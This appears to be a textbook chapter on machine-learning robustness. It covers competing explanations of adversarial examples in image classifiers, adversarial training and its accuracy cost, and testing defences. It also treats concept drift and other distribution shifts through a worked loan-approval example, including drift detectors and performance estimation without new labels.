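Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller perturbation limit. The new network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one, so the procedure either left some non-robust features in the images or didn't address every cause of the vulnerability.

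### Bugs, copies and shortcuts

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. To attack one network, he trained ten others on the same task, then altered each image in steps that pushed the first network towards a wrong class while keeping the other ten right. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the changes, the resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Images made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the first network 99.6% of the time and a new one 52.1% of the time.

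Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds of image, using the fixed rule. The network trained on images from ordinary attacks correctly classified 23.7% of unaltered test photographs. The one trained on his images correctly classified 2.5% and gave the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible shapes. He calls his adversarial examples "bugs", meaning faults of a particular classifier rather than properties of the data.

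Bugs can also arise from overfitting. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of his black and white images, a tenth of them mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9% of the training set. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its classification of almost every test image, although a simple linear rule would have withstood a change of 0.9. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The overfitted network was fragile because its decision boundary had bent around the mislabelled images.

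In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can be bugs and say they never meant to deny it. They argue that fixing every bug would still leave a model open to attack as long as it relied on non-robust features. They also point out that Nakkiran's images don't fool other networks or teach them anything useful, as one would expect if attacks transfer because different networks learn the same features. In the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs, and transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also treats adversarial examples that are bugs separately from those that exploit non-robust features.

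Another objection is that the mislabelled photographs might only teach a new network to copy the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn a task from another model's mistakes on the training set, or from its answers on unrelated images. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs. If it copies features instead, the old network must have relied on features that work on real photographs, or the new one would do badly on them. This seems right, and it means the objection describes the result more than it challenges it.

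Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks without labels on the robust and non-robust image sets, using three kinds of self-supervised learning: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal responses and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with ordinary images. They included ordinary supervised training as a fourth method.

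On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Under supervised training alone, Ilyas and colleagues' figures had been almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with supervision, but poorly between training methods, even with the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, comparable to the patch in a backdoor attack.

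This comparison goes too far in one respect, because an attacker adds a backdoor patch to the data, whereas non-robust features already occur in ordinary photographs. If they did not, the mislabelling experiment would have failed. Ilyas and colleagues' claim about supervised classifiers therefore still holds, but the broader idea that any good learner would discover and use these features does not.

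Li and colleagues' other result weakens the case for the robust training set. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is more reliable than projected gradient descent alone. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained in the ordinary way on such a set had a robust accuracy of 18.93%, close to the 21.85% in the original paper. But with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the worst of the four training methods gave a robust accuracy of 0.23% or 1.16%, depending on the model used to build the set. Removing non-robust features in this way evidently protects against some small changes but not others.

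### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues begin with a fact that surprises nobody, which is that image classifiers make mistakes on noisy images. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every number in an image. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that the model gets wrong. If the model is linear, its decision boundary is flat, and only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push an image across it. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image contains. A boundary at distance d therefore gives an error rate of Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

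d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away (0.1 × 2.33). A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 5.54 from the original (σ × √3,072). A model that fails on only one in a hundred changes of size 5.54 must therefore also fail on some change of size 0.23, which is 24 times smaller.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still held. For each test photograph, they estimated how much noise would produce a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models were close to the formula's predictions, so a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain why the errors were so near.

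The formula can mislead for individual images, because the rate of one type of error is a poor guide to how near other types are. When Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack free to produce any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur.

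The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a guarantee that holds for any shape of boundary. If the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee covers only the noisy copies, so the link for clean images rests on the measurements.

If the link holds, a method that improves one kind of robustness should improve the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced errors on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attacks. However, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better on noisy images, which they attribute to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

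Goodfellow and colleagues had seemed to find the reverse in 2014, when they trained networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. The networks still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples with one type of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. The formula suggests why the noise made little difference. Even if training cut the error rate at σ = 0.25 to one in a million, the nearest error could still be only about 1.2 away, while an attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.25 has an ℓ2 size of 7.

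Ilyas and colleagues object that the noise account doesn't explain why models make errors on noisy inputs. This is a fair criticism if it is meant as a complete explanation, because the account shows only that nearby errors are unsurprising given how a model performs on such inputs.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

All three explanations predict that small attacks will succeed, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that they do. That attacks transfer between models is also only weak evidence, because linear models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, and models trained on the same data learn similar features.

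The mislabelling experiment is more informative. A network trained on adversarial examples from standard attacks learned something that applied to real photographs, so those attacks must change features that are useful for classifying them. A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned nothing that applied, as expected if those images were only bugs. The robust training set tests the linear explanation, which attributes the weakness to the nearly linear parts of the network. Ilyas and colleagues kept those parts and changed only the data, and the network became considerably more robust, at least to ℓ2 attacks. The noise account predicts that errors on noisy images and distance to the nearest error will change together, which held for photographs but not for the adversarially trained digit network.

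The explanations are otherwise compatible, because they describe different things. Suppose each of an image's 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey for dogs and 0.01 darker for cats, with independent random variation of 0.3. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels classifies more than 99.9% of images correctly. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 towards the other class, the classifier gets more than 99.9% wrong. The attack succeeds because the small changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. The brightness difference is a useful, non-robust feature. The nearest misclassified input to a typical image is at an ℓ2 distance of 1, as Ford and colleagues' formula predicts.

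### Adversarial training and its cost

If ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid non-robust features, developers can change what they train it to do. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimize the loss after the worst change within the perturbation budget:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximize over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the loss L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

This is a min-max problem, and developers solve it approximately by alternating between its two parts. They hold the weights fixed and attack a batch of training images, usually with projected gradient descent. Then they adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. They have to repeat the attack for every batch because each adjustment changes which alterations are worst. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch, so each adjustment took about eight gradient calculations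 instead of one.

Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 70.90% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% after ordinary training. But its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 90.83%, down from 95.25%, so its error rate on them nearly doubled. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If every attack uses the full budget and all other photographs are unaltered, the robust network gives more correct answers once attacks make up about 6% of inputs.

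The two invented measurements show how training for robustness can reduce accuracy. A model trained to withstand changes of 0.2 has to rely on A instead of B, so its accuracy on unaltered animals is 84% instead of 98%. Discarding B also leaves less information in each training example, which is why Ilyas and colleagues expect robust training to need more data.

Making a model more robust doesn't always make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on an equal mix of ordinary images and one-step attacks, and its error rate on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust. On CIFAR-10, however, the trade-off has persisted. Robey trained two network designs with different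 weightings of accuracy and robustness, and in both designs the more robust networks were less accurate on ordinary images.

The 70.90% figure dates from 2019 and is not a current record. It also can't be compared with results for the other common CIFAR-10 budget, an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. That budget allows all 3,072 numbers in an image to change by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the budget in Ilyas and colleagues' test. Robey's thesis reports a training method that improved on the best earlier results at 8/255 in both robust and ordinary accuracy. A better method can therefore improve both, even though each method still has to trade one for the other.

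### Testing a defence against attacks designed for it

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because some defences disrupt the search for errors without moving the errors further from the original input. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels before the network receives the image. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, as it was for the loan model, and projected gradient descent makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient for the network alone, follow it, and make changes large enough to move pixels to the next level.

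Ford and colleagues examined several published defences of this kind, including rounding, image compression and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only hid the gradients. None improved performance in Gaussian noise either, so their designers could have seen a sign of the problem by testing with random noise. Passing such a test wouldn't prove that a defence works, but the test takes little compute and doesn't depend on gradients. By 2019, researchers had published hundreds of papers on defences, but Ford and colleagues knew of only one, on adversarial training, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

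Adversarial training can appear more effective than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of one-step adversarial examples made with its own gradients, down from 89.4% for the original network. But it misclassified 19.6% of those made for the original network, which should have fooled it less often. The attack using its own gradients was therefore not finding the most damaging changes to the inputs.

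Stronger general-purpose attacks reduce this risk. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, replacing projected gradient descent with AutoAttack lowered measured robust accuracy from 14.35% to 12.37%. But no fixed set of attacks can cover every defence. A real attacker can study a particular defence and look for a way around it, so its testers have to do the same.

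## Concept drift and how it differs from invalid input

Concept drift is a change over time in P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y given input X, so the correct answer for the same input can change. The input is still valid, unlike an income that a lender's database has stored wrongly. Concept drift and invalid inputs can both make a model less accurate, and a data fault can change the lender's records in the same way that concept drift does.

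### Which part of the distribution changes

Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, distinguish three kinds of shift by which part of P(X, Y) changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, as when more low-income people apply for loans but each income group repays at its old rate. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the mix of inputs with each label, stays the same, as when more patients have flu during an epidemic but the symptoms of flu don't change.

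These categories overlap. During the epidemic, more patients have a fever, which changes P(X), and a patient with a fever is more likely than before to have flu, which changes P(Y|X). Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, point out that if one of these probabilities changes, at least one of the others must change too.

Many researchers use "concept drift" more broadly. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, apply it to any change in P(X, Y). They call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts only unforeseeable changes as concept drift, which excludes the yearly arrival of summer. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, such as a fox shown to a model trained only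 on cats and dogs, while others use the same term for any sudden drift.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, also count changes in the sensors that record the data as drift. By their definition, a data fault that alters the recorded distribution is drift too. The narrow definition is more useful to a lender deciding how to respond, because a faulty database needs to be repaired, while outdated answers are usually fixed by retraining the model.

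### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Suppose the share of low earners who repay their loans rises from 40% to 70%. The drift is sudden if the rate jumps, for example when a new welfare benefit takes effect. It is gradual if some borrowers still repay at the old rate while a growing share repay at the new one. It is incremental if all borrowers share one rate that rises slowly from 40% to 70%. Gradual and incremental drift would look the same in the lender's records, because the overall rate would be 55% both when half the borrowers have moved to the new rate and when a single shared rate is halfway through its rise.

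Drift is recurring if an old pattern returns, for example if low earners repay less often every winter. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), recurring drift requires a model to recall what it learned earlier, while severe drift requires it to forget much of it. A lender with recurring drift might therefore save last winter's model.

Researchers usually don't count a momentary disturbance as drift. Bayram and colleagues describe a proposal that a new distribution must last for more than one point in time to count as drift, which separates drift from outliers. This rule doesn't separate drift from data faults, since a database can stay broken for months.

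### Three changes to the loan model

The table shows the loan model in three cases. Under concept drift, repayment among low earners rises from 40% to 70%. Under covariate shift, the share of applicants with low incomes rises from 50% to 80%. Under a data fault, the database records half of the high earners as low earners. The last row gives the accuracy of the best rule that uses only recorded income. The lender could find this rule by retraining on enough new records.

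| | Original | Concept drift | Covariate shift | Data fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a low recorded income | 50% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Repayment among them | 40% | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| Repayment among applicants with a high recorded income | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Repayment among all applicants | 67.5% | 82.5% | 51% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy of the unchanged model | 0.775 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
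| Accuracy of the best rule | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.67 | 0.675 |

Under concept drift, the inputs look unchanged, but the model is now correct for only 30% of low earners. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.625. Retraining would help substantially, because a model that predicted repayment for everyone would now be right 82.5% of the time.

Under covariate shift, the model's accuracy within each group stays the same, but the group on which it is less accurate makes up a larger share of the inputs. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67. Retraining wouldn't help, because the model's rule is still the best one available.

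Under the data fault, the applicants recorded as having a low income are the real low earners (50% of all applicants) and the misrecorded high earners (25%). Their repayment rate is (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.95) / 0.75, or about 58%. That is 18 percentage points higher than before the fault, even though nobody behaves differently. The probability of repayment given an applicant's true income hasn't changed, but the probability given the recorded income has, so the invalid inputs look like concept drift.

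The lender couldn't tell from these records alone that a fault had occurred, because every number in the first five rows would be the same if the share of low earners had really risen to 75% and their repayment rate to 58%. The lender would need outside evidence, such as payslips or a log of database errors.

A lender that mistook the fault for drift might retrain the model on the faulty records. The new model would predict repayment for everyone, and accuracy would rise from 0.55 to 0.675, so the retraining would appear to have worked. But repairing the database would have restored accuracy to 0.775. Retraining would also raise the share of applicants who receive a loan and default from 1.25% to 32.5%, because the new model would approve all the real low earners.

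### Detecting drift from inputs or from errors

Input-based detectors compare recent inputs with older ones and need no labels. If 80 of the next 100 loan applicants have low incomes instead of the usual 50 or so, the difference is six standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The same detector would miss a rise in repayment rates among low earners, because their applications wouldn't change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites benchmark evidence that detectors without labels miss a change in P(Y|X) unless P(X) also changes.

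Error-based detectors watch how often the model is wrong. Bayram and colleagues describe a widely used one called the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After n outcomes, it calculates the share of predictions that were wrong, p, and the standard deviation of that share:

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

DDM stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from the point at which p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and it signals drift when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. Suppose the loan model's p + s is lowest after 1,000 outcomes, with an error rate of 22.5% and a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The drift threshold is then about 26.5%. If the error rate on new applicants jumps to 37.5%, p + s reaches that threshold after roughly 220 more outcomes. ADWIN, another popular detector,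 splits a window of recent results into an older and a newer part and signals drift if their average error rates differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

Error-based detectors can miss changes in P(Y|X) that don't affect the error rate. If repayment rose from 40% to 45% among low earners and from 95% to 100% among high earners, the loan model's accuracy would still be 0.775. Hinder and colleagues consider the connection between real drift and a model's loss too loose for general monitoring. Missing such changes matters less to a lender that only wants to know whether its predictions have become worse.

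Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. The table gives three detectors' average ranks for sudden changes, where 1 is the best and 14 the worst.

| Detector | What it monitors | Features reordered | One class relabelled | High values of one feature removed |
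|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

As expected, the input-based detector did badly when the inputs stayed the same and one class received a new label. It also ranked near the bottom when high values disappeared, although this changes P(X), so a detector that monitors the inputs can still miss a change in them. It did best on reordered features. The benchmark counts this as drift, but in a real database the most natural cause would be a data fault in which a program writes values into the wrong columns. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

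### Late labels and the choice of window

In the benchmark, error-based detectors received each label right after the prediction. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) says that production systems rarely work this way, and a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. If it takes 220 outcomes to detect drift and each outcome arrives a year late, the lender will use the outdated model for at least a year before the alarm. The lender would never receive outcomes for low earners, because it refuses all their loan applications.

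*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how delayed labels affect drift detection in a simulated mental-health application. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors of its 22 input features gave no reliable signal. An error-based detector raised an alarm soon after the decline began if labels arrived instantly, and several steps later if they took a week. When labels took months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector never raised an alarm during the simulation.

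How a detector divides the data also affects what it finds. Suppose repayment among low earners rises steadily from 40% to 70% over a year. A detector that compares the averages for the two halves of the year would find a rise from 47.5% to 62.5%, half the actual change. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue in *The Window Dilemma* (2026) that drift detection is ill-posed, both for this reason and because users can seldom check whether a detected drift is real.

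Gower-Winter and colleagues tested models on 11 datasets and found that ordinary models often did better than models that reset themselves after detecting drift. Some of the ordinary models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and one version retrained on recent data at fixed intervals. Many of the drift-aware models used simpler classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detecting drift. The researchers conclude that the choice of classifier often matters more than awareness of drift. Retraining on a schedule avoids the need to detect drift, but it still requires prompt labels and correct records. If a lender's database were faulty, retraining every month would train its model on the errors without the lender noticing.

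### Estimating performance without new labels

When labels arrive late, a lender can try to estimate the model's current accuracy from old labelled records and new unlabelled ones. Two common methods for doing this make opposite assumptions about why the inputs changed.

Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed but P(Y|X) hasn't. It weights each old record by the frequency of its features in the new data divided by their frequency in the old data. If the share of low earners rises from 50% to 80%, each low earner's old record gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each high earner's gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Low earners whom the loan model classified correctly made up 30% of the old applicants, and correctly classified high earners made up 47.5%, so the model's estimated accuracy on the new applicants is 1.6 × 0.300 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.67, which is correct.

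Optimal transport assumes that the people and their outcomes are the same as before but their recorded features have changed. It pairs each new record with an old one to minimize the total distance between pairs, and gives the new record the old one's label. Under the data fault, 75% of new records show low income, compared with 50% of old ones. This pairing therefore matches a quarter of the new records, all showing low income, with old records of high earners, 95% of whom repaid. The estimated accuracy is 0.300 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.55, which is also correct.

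Each method fails when the other's assumption holds, and both miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

| Change to the loan example | True accuracy | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income share rises to 80% | 0.67 | 0.775 | 0.67 | 0.505 |
| Half of high earners stored as low | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.688 | 0.55 |
| Low-income repayment rises to 70% | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

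Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, found the same pattern with data from a music streaming service. Their model predicts churn (users not renewing their subscriptions) partly from how much each user listens. Recorded listening can fall because users listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because of a failed join, in which the database can't match users to their listening records and fills in zeros, even though these users are no more likely to leave than before.

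Leest and colleagues simulated a change in behaviour by including more of the less active users, and a failed join by setting the listening features to zero for a random half of the records. They estimated the model's F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the users who leave and few of its churn predictions are wrong. The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate.

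| Change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the failed join, importance weighting treated active users with missing records like the inactive users who had zeros in the old data. When users really did listen less, optimal transport made the reverse mistake because it kept their old outcomes. When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave the smallest error, perhaps because their effects on F1 partly cancelled out. Correcting for the wrong cause can therefore produce a larger error than making no correction.

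### Reproducing each change separately

To address this, Leest and colleagues reproduce both changes on old records whose labels are known. They first use the database's logs to find what went wrong in recording. If the logs show that 30% of joins now fail, they blank out the affected features in a random 30% of the old records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then apply importance weighting, but calculate the weights only from features or records that the fault didn't affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered, weighted records and score it against the known labels. Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much performance the lender or streaming service would gain by repairing that fault.

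Calculating the weights from unaffected records works only if the fault is equally likely to affect any person's record. The loan example doesn't meet this condition, because the fault affects only high earners. Two thirds of the unaffected records belong to low earners, so the lender would wrongly conclude that the low-income share had risen from 50% to 67%. It would have to calculate the weights from another feature that the fault didn't affect, such as the applicant's age.

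Leest and colleagues tested the remedy on 12 public datasets with population differences and on three that span a period of time, covering churn, taxi trips and loan defaults. They added faults such as missing values, stale data and changed units. Reproducing both changes generally gave the most accurate estimates. For churn with missing values, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.068 with this method, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.157 for optimal transport and 0.112 for assuming no change.

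The loan results were mixed. With missing values, the remedy estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change, but importance weighting (1.8) and optimal transport (1.6) did almost as well. For F1, assuming no change had a slightly smaller error (0.029) than the remedy (0.034).

The remedy also improved estimates of which repairs were worthwhile. In a 12-week simulation of churn monitoring, ranking repairs by the size of the visible fault would have led an engineer to choose badly. In week 6, a join failed for many users but had little effect, while a changed payment code did more harm. In week 12, updating stale listening data would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more of the users who left.

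These tests used simulated faults, and the main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified each one. Errors grew when some faults went unidentified. The method also failed to predict a sharp fall in performance in week 8 of the churn simulation. The fall happened even without the added faults and coincided with a near doubling of the churn rate. Leest and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but concept drift would produce this kind of failure because the method takes its labels from the old data.

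### Whether a model can be robust to a changed concept

Robustness to concept drift can sound contradictory. When someone slightly alters a photograph of a dog, a robust model keeps its answer, because the photograph still shows a dog. When low earners start to repay, a model that keeps its answer is wrong. The input is valid in both cases, but the right answer has changed only in the second. A model with perfect local robustness could therefore fail completely under concept drift.

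The contradiction disappears if the target is the model's accuracy instead of its individual predictions. The modifier is then P(Y|X), and the question is whether accuracy stays above a minimum as P(Y|X) varies over a stated range. Suppose the minimum is 0.65 and the repayment rate among low earners ranges from 40% to 70%. A model that always predicts repayment is robust, with an accuracy between 0.675 and 0.825, but the loan model isn't, because its accuracy falls to 0.625. However, this kind of robustness is only a hedge. The constant model is ten points less accurate today, and its accuracy would be 0.525 if repayment among low earners fell to 10%.

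A better way to make a model robust is to use relations that last. Suppose people repay 95% of the time if they have enough money left after rent and bills to cover the instalments, and 15% of the time if they don't. All high earners have enough, but only 31% of low earners do, which gives low earners their original repayment rate of 40%. Rents then fall, 69% of low earners have enough, and their repayment rate rises to 70%. A model that uses spare money instead of income would have an accuracy of 0.92 before the change and 0.93 after. It would change its predictions for many low earners without retraining, because their inputs would change.

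The same event is concept drift for a model that uses income, but covariate shift for one that uses spare money. Bayram and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for conditions that affect the answer but aren't among a model's features. Their example is a model that predicts temperatures from place and date alone and becomes inaccurate as the climate changes. Adding the hidden condition to the features can turn concept drift into a change the model can handle.

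Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the relations that last. Tamang and colleagues explain that models trained to minimize average loss often learn spurious features, which predict the label only in the training data, and miss features that are causally related to it. Old records may not be enough to tell these two kinds of features apart, just as they were not enough to tell the loan model that used the form from the one that used payroll records.

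Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the difference can be large in practice. They trained models on one school year to predict whether students would answer their next exercise correctly, and tested them on later years. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A simple model that estimates whether a student has mastered each skill began at about 0.84 and lost about 0.03 over four years. A neural network that uses attention to decide which earlier exercises are most relevant began at about 0.92 but lost about 0.17, ending below the simple model.

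Size doesn't explain these losses well, because a second attention-based network declined more than a network of another type with about three times as many adjustable weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that attention picked up long-range patterns that depended on a particular year's curriculum. They didn't measure which part of the distribution had changed, so covariate shift may account for some of the decline.

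Even a causal relation can change. If a new law let borrowers default without penalty, even people with plenty of spare money might stop repaying. A model trained before the law could not detect this change from a loan application. When P(Y|X) changes for every feature the model could use, and the change reverses the best prediction, someone has to retrain the model or rewrite its rule.

Not every change in P(Y|X) calls for retraining, though. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) overstates the case when it says that adaptation is required after real concept drift because the old decision boundary is obsolete. If repayment among low earners rose only from 40% to 48%, the loan model's accuracy would fall from 0.775 to 0.735, but the old rule would still be the best because most low earners would still default. Retraining would help this lender only once the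 repayment rate passed 50%.

Tan and colleagues propose counting recovery from temporary failure as robustness. By that definition, a lender that notices the drift and retrains has a robust system, even though the original model wasn't robust. If 70% of low earners repaid, about 50 outcomes from them would probably be enough to show that the old rule was wrong. To get those outcomes, the lender would have to approve some applicants who its model predicts will default.

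## Tests that reveal exposure to distribution change

A model's exposure to a change is how much accuracy it would lose if the change happened, regardless of how likely the change is. A robustness test estimates exposure by measuring a fixed model's performance on inputs or a data distribution that the tester has deliberately changed. For example, a lender can estimate before deployment how much accuracy its model would lose if repayment rates changed, even if the lender couldn't detect that change after deployment.

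### From reliance to exposure

Many robustness tests change one feature and keep the labels. The argument that such a test reveals exposure to distribution change has three premises:

1. If a model loses accuracy when a tester changes a feature and keeps the labels, the model relies on that feature.
2. After deployment, the feature's frequency, its recording or its link to the label may change.
3. A model that relies on the feature can lose accuracy when any of these changes.

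The model is therefore exposed to those changes, but the test shows only what the model relies on. Someone who knows the lender's database and borrowers has to judge whether the database might misrecord incomes or repayment rates might change.

Suppose a tester shuffles the recorded incomes among all applicants and leaves the outcomes unchanged. The loan model still predicts default for half of the applicants and repayment for the other half, but its predictions are now unrelated to who repays. Since 32.5% of applicants default and 67.5% repay, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.5 × 0.675 = 0.50. The table compares this loss of accuracy with the effects of three real changes, for the loan model and for a constant model that always predicts repayment.

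| Change | Loan model (0.775 before) | Loss | Always "repayment" (0.675 before) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incomes shuffled | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.675 | 0 |
| Low-income share rises to 80% | 0.670 | 0.105 | 0.510 | 0.165 |
| Both groups repay at 67.5% | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.675 | 0 |
| Low-income repayment falls to 10% | 0.925 | −0.150 | 0.525 | 0.150 |

Shuffling recorded incomes reduces the loan model's performance exactly as much as concept drift that makes both groups repay at the same rate. In both cases, recorded income carries no information about the outcome. A test that changes only inputs can therefore measure exposure to one kind of concept drift, in which an input loses all connection to the outcome. When the model uses several features, the two drops in performance can differ, because shuffling also separates an applicant's income from their rent, job and age.

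Shuffling income doesn't affect the constant model, which ignores income, but its performance drops more than the loan model's when low earners become more common. A model can be exposed to a change in a feature it doesn't use, because the feature is still related to the outcome. Low reliance on a feature therefore rules out exposure to faults in recording that feature, but not to covariate shift or concept drift.

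Relying on a feature can also help a model when the data change. If the repayment rate among low-income borrowers falls to 10%, the loan model becomes more accurate, because it already predicted default for that group. The shuffling test shows that the model relies on income, but how much its accuracy shifts, and in which direction, depends on the change.

### A test for each kind of change

A tester can use old labelled records to test a model against all three kinds of change, but must alter something different for each. The last column of the table shows how far each change can go before the loan model's accuracy falls below 0.70.

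| Change | What the tester alters | What the tester has to assume | Limit for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How much each record counts | The new mix of applicants | Low-income share of 71% |
| Data fault | Recorded incomes | How the fault changes them | 17% of high earners stored as low |
| Concept drift | Outcomes | How repayment would change | Low-income repayment of 55% |

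Testing a model's exposure to covariate shift requires only reweighting the old data. If the share of low earners is q, the loan model's accuracy is 0.60q + 0.95(1 − q), which falls to 0.70 when q is about 71%. The estimate is reliable only if the old data include enough of the people who become more common. The effects of data faults are also fairly easy to test, because a fault doesn't change who repays, so the old outcomes still apply.

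Concept drift is harder to test because the old outcomes reflect the old repayment rates. The tester has to invent new outcomes, for example by relabelling a quarter of the low earners who defaulted as having repaid. This raises their repayment rate from 40% to 55% and lowers the model's accuracy to 0.70. However, the old records contain no evidence that repayment would change in this way.

Testing each change separately can also mislead. Leest and colleagues point out that the same failed join may be harmless in one population and damaging in another. In the loan example, storing half of the high earners as low earners lowers accuracy by 0.225 when high earners are half of all applicants, but by only 0.09 when they are a fifth. If the low-income share rises to 80% and the fault then occurs, accuracy is 0.58, whereas adding the two separately measured losses would have predicted 0.445.

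### Worst-case loss over a set of distributions

A lender that doesn't know which change to expect can search a whole set of plausible distributions, 𝒫, for the one on which the model does worst:

sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, which stays fixed during testing, ℓ is the loss, and E_P is the average over the distribution P. The supremum, sup, is the highest value that this average reaches or approaches. The tester is looking for the worst population, whereas an evasion attacker looks for the worst change to a single input. Some developers also use this expression in training, to choose a model with a low worst-case loss.

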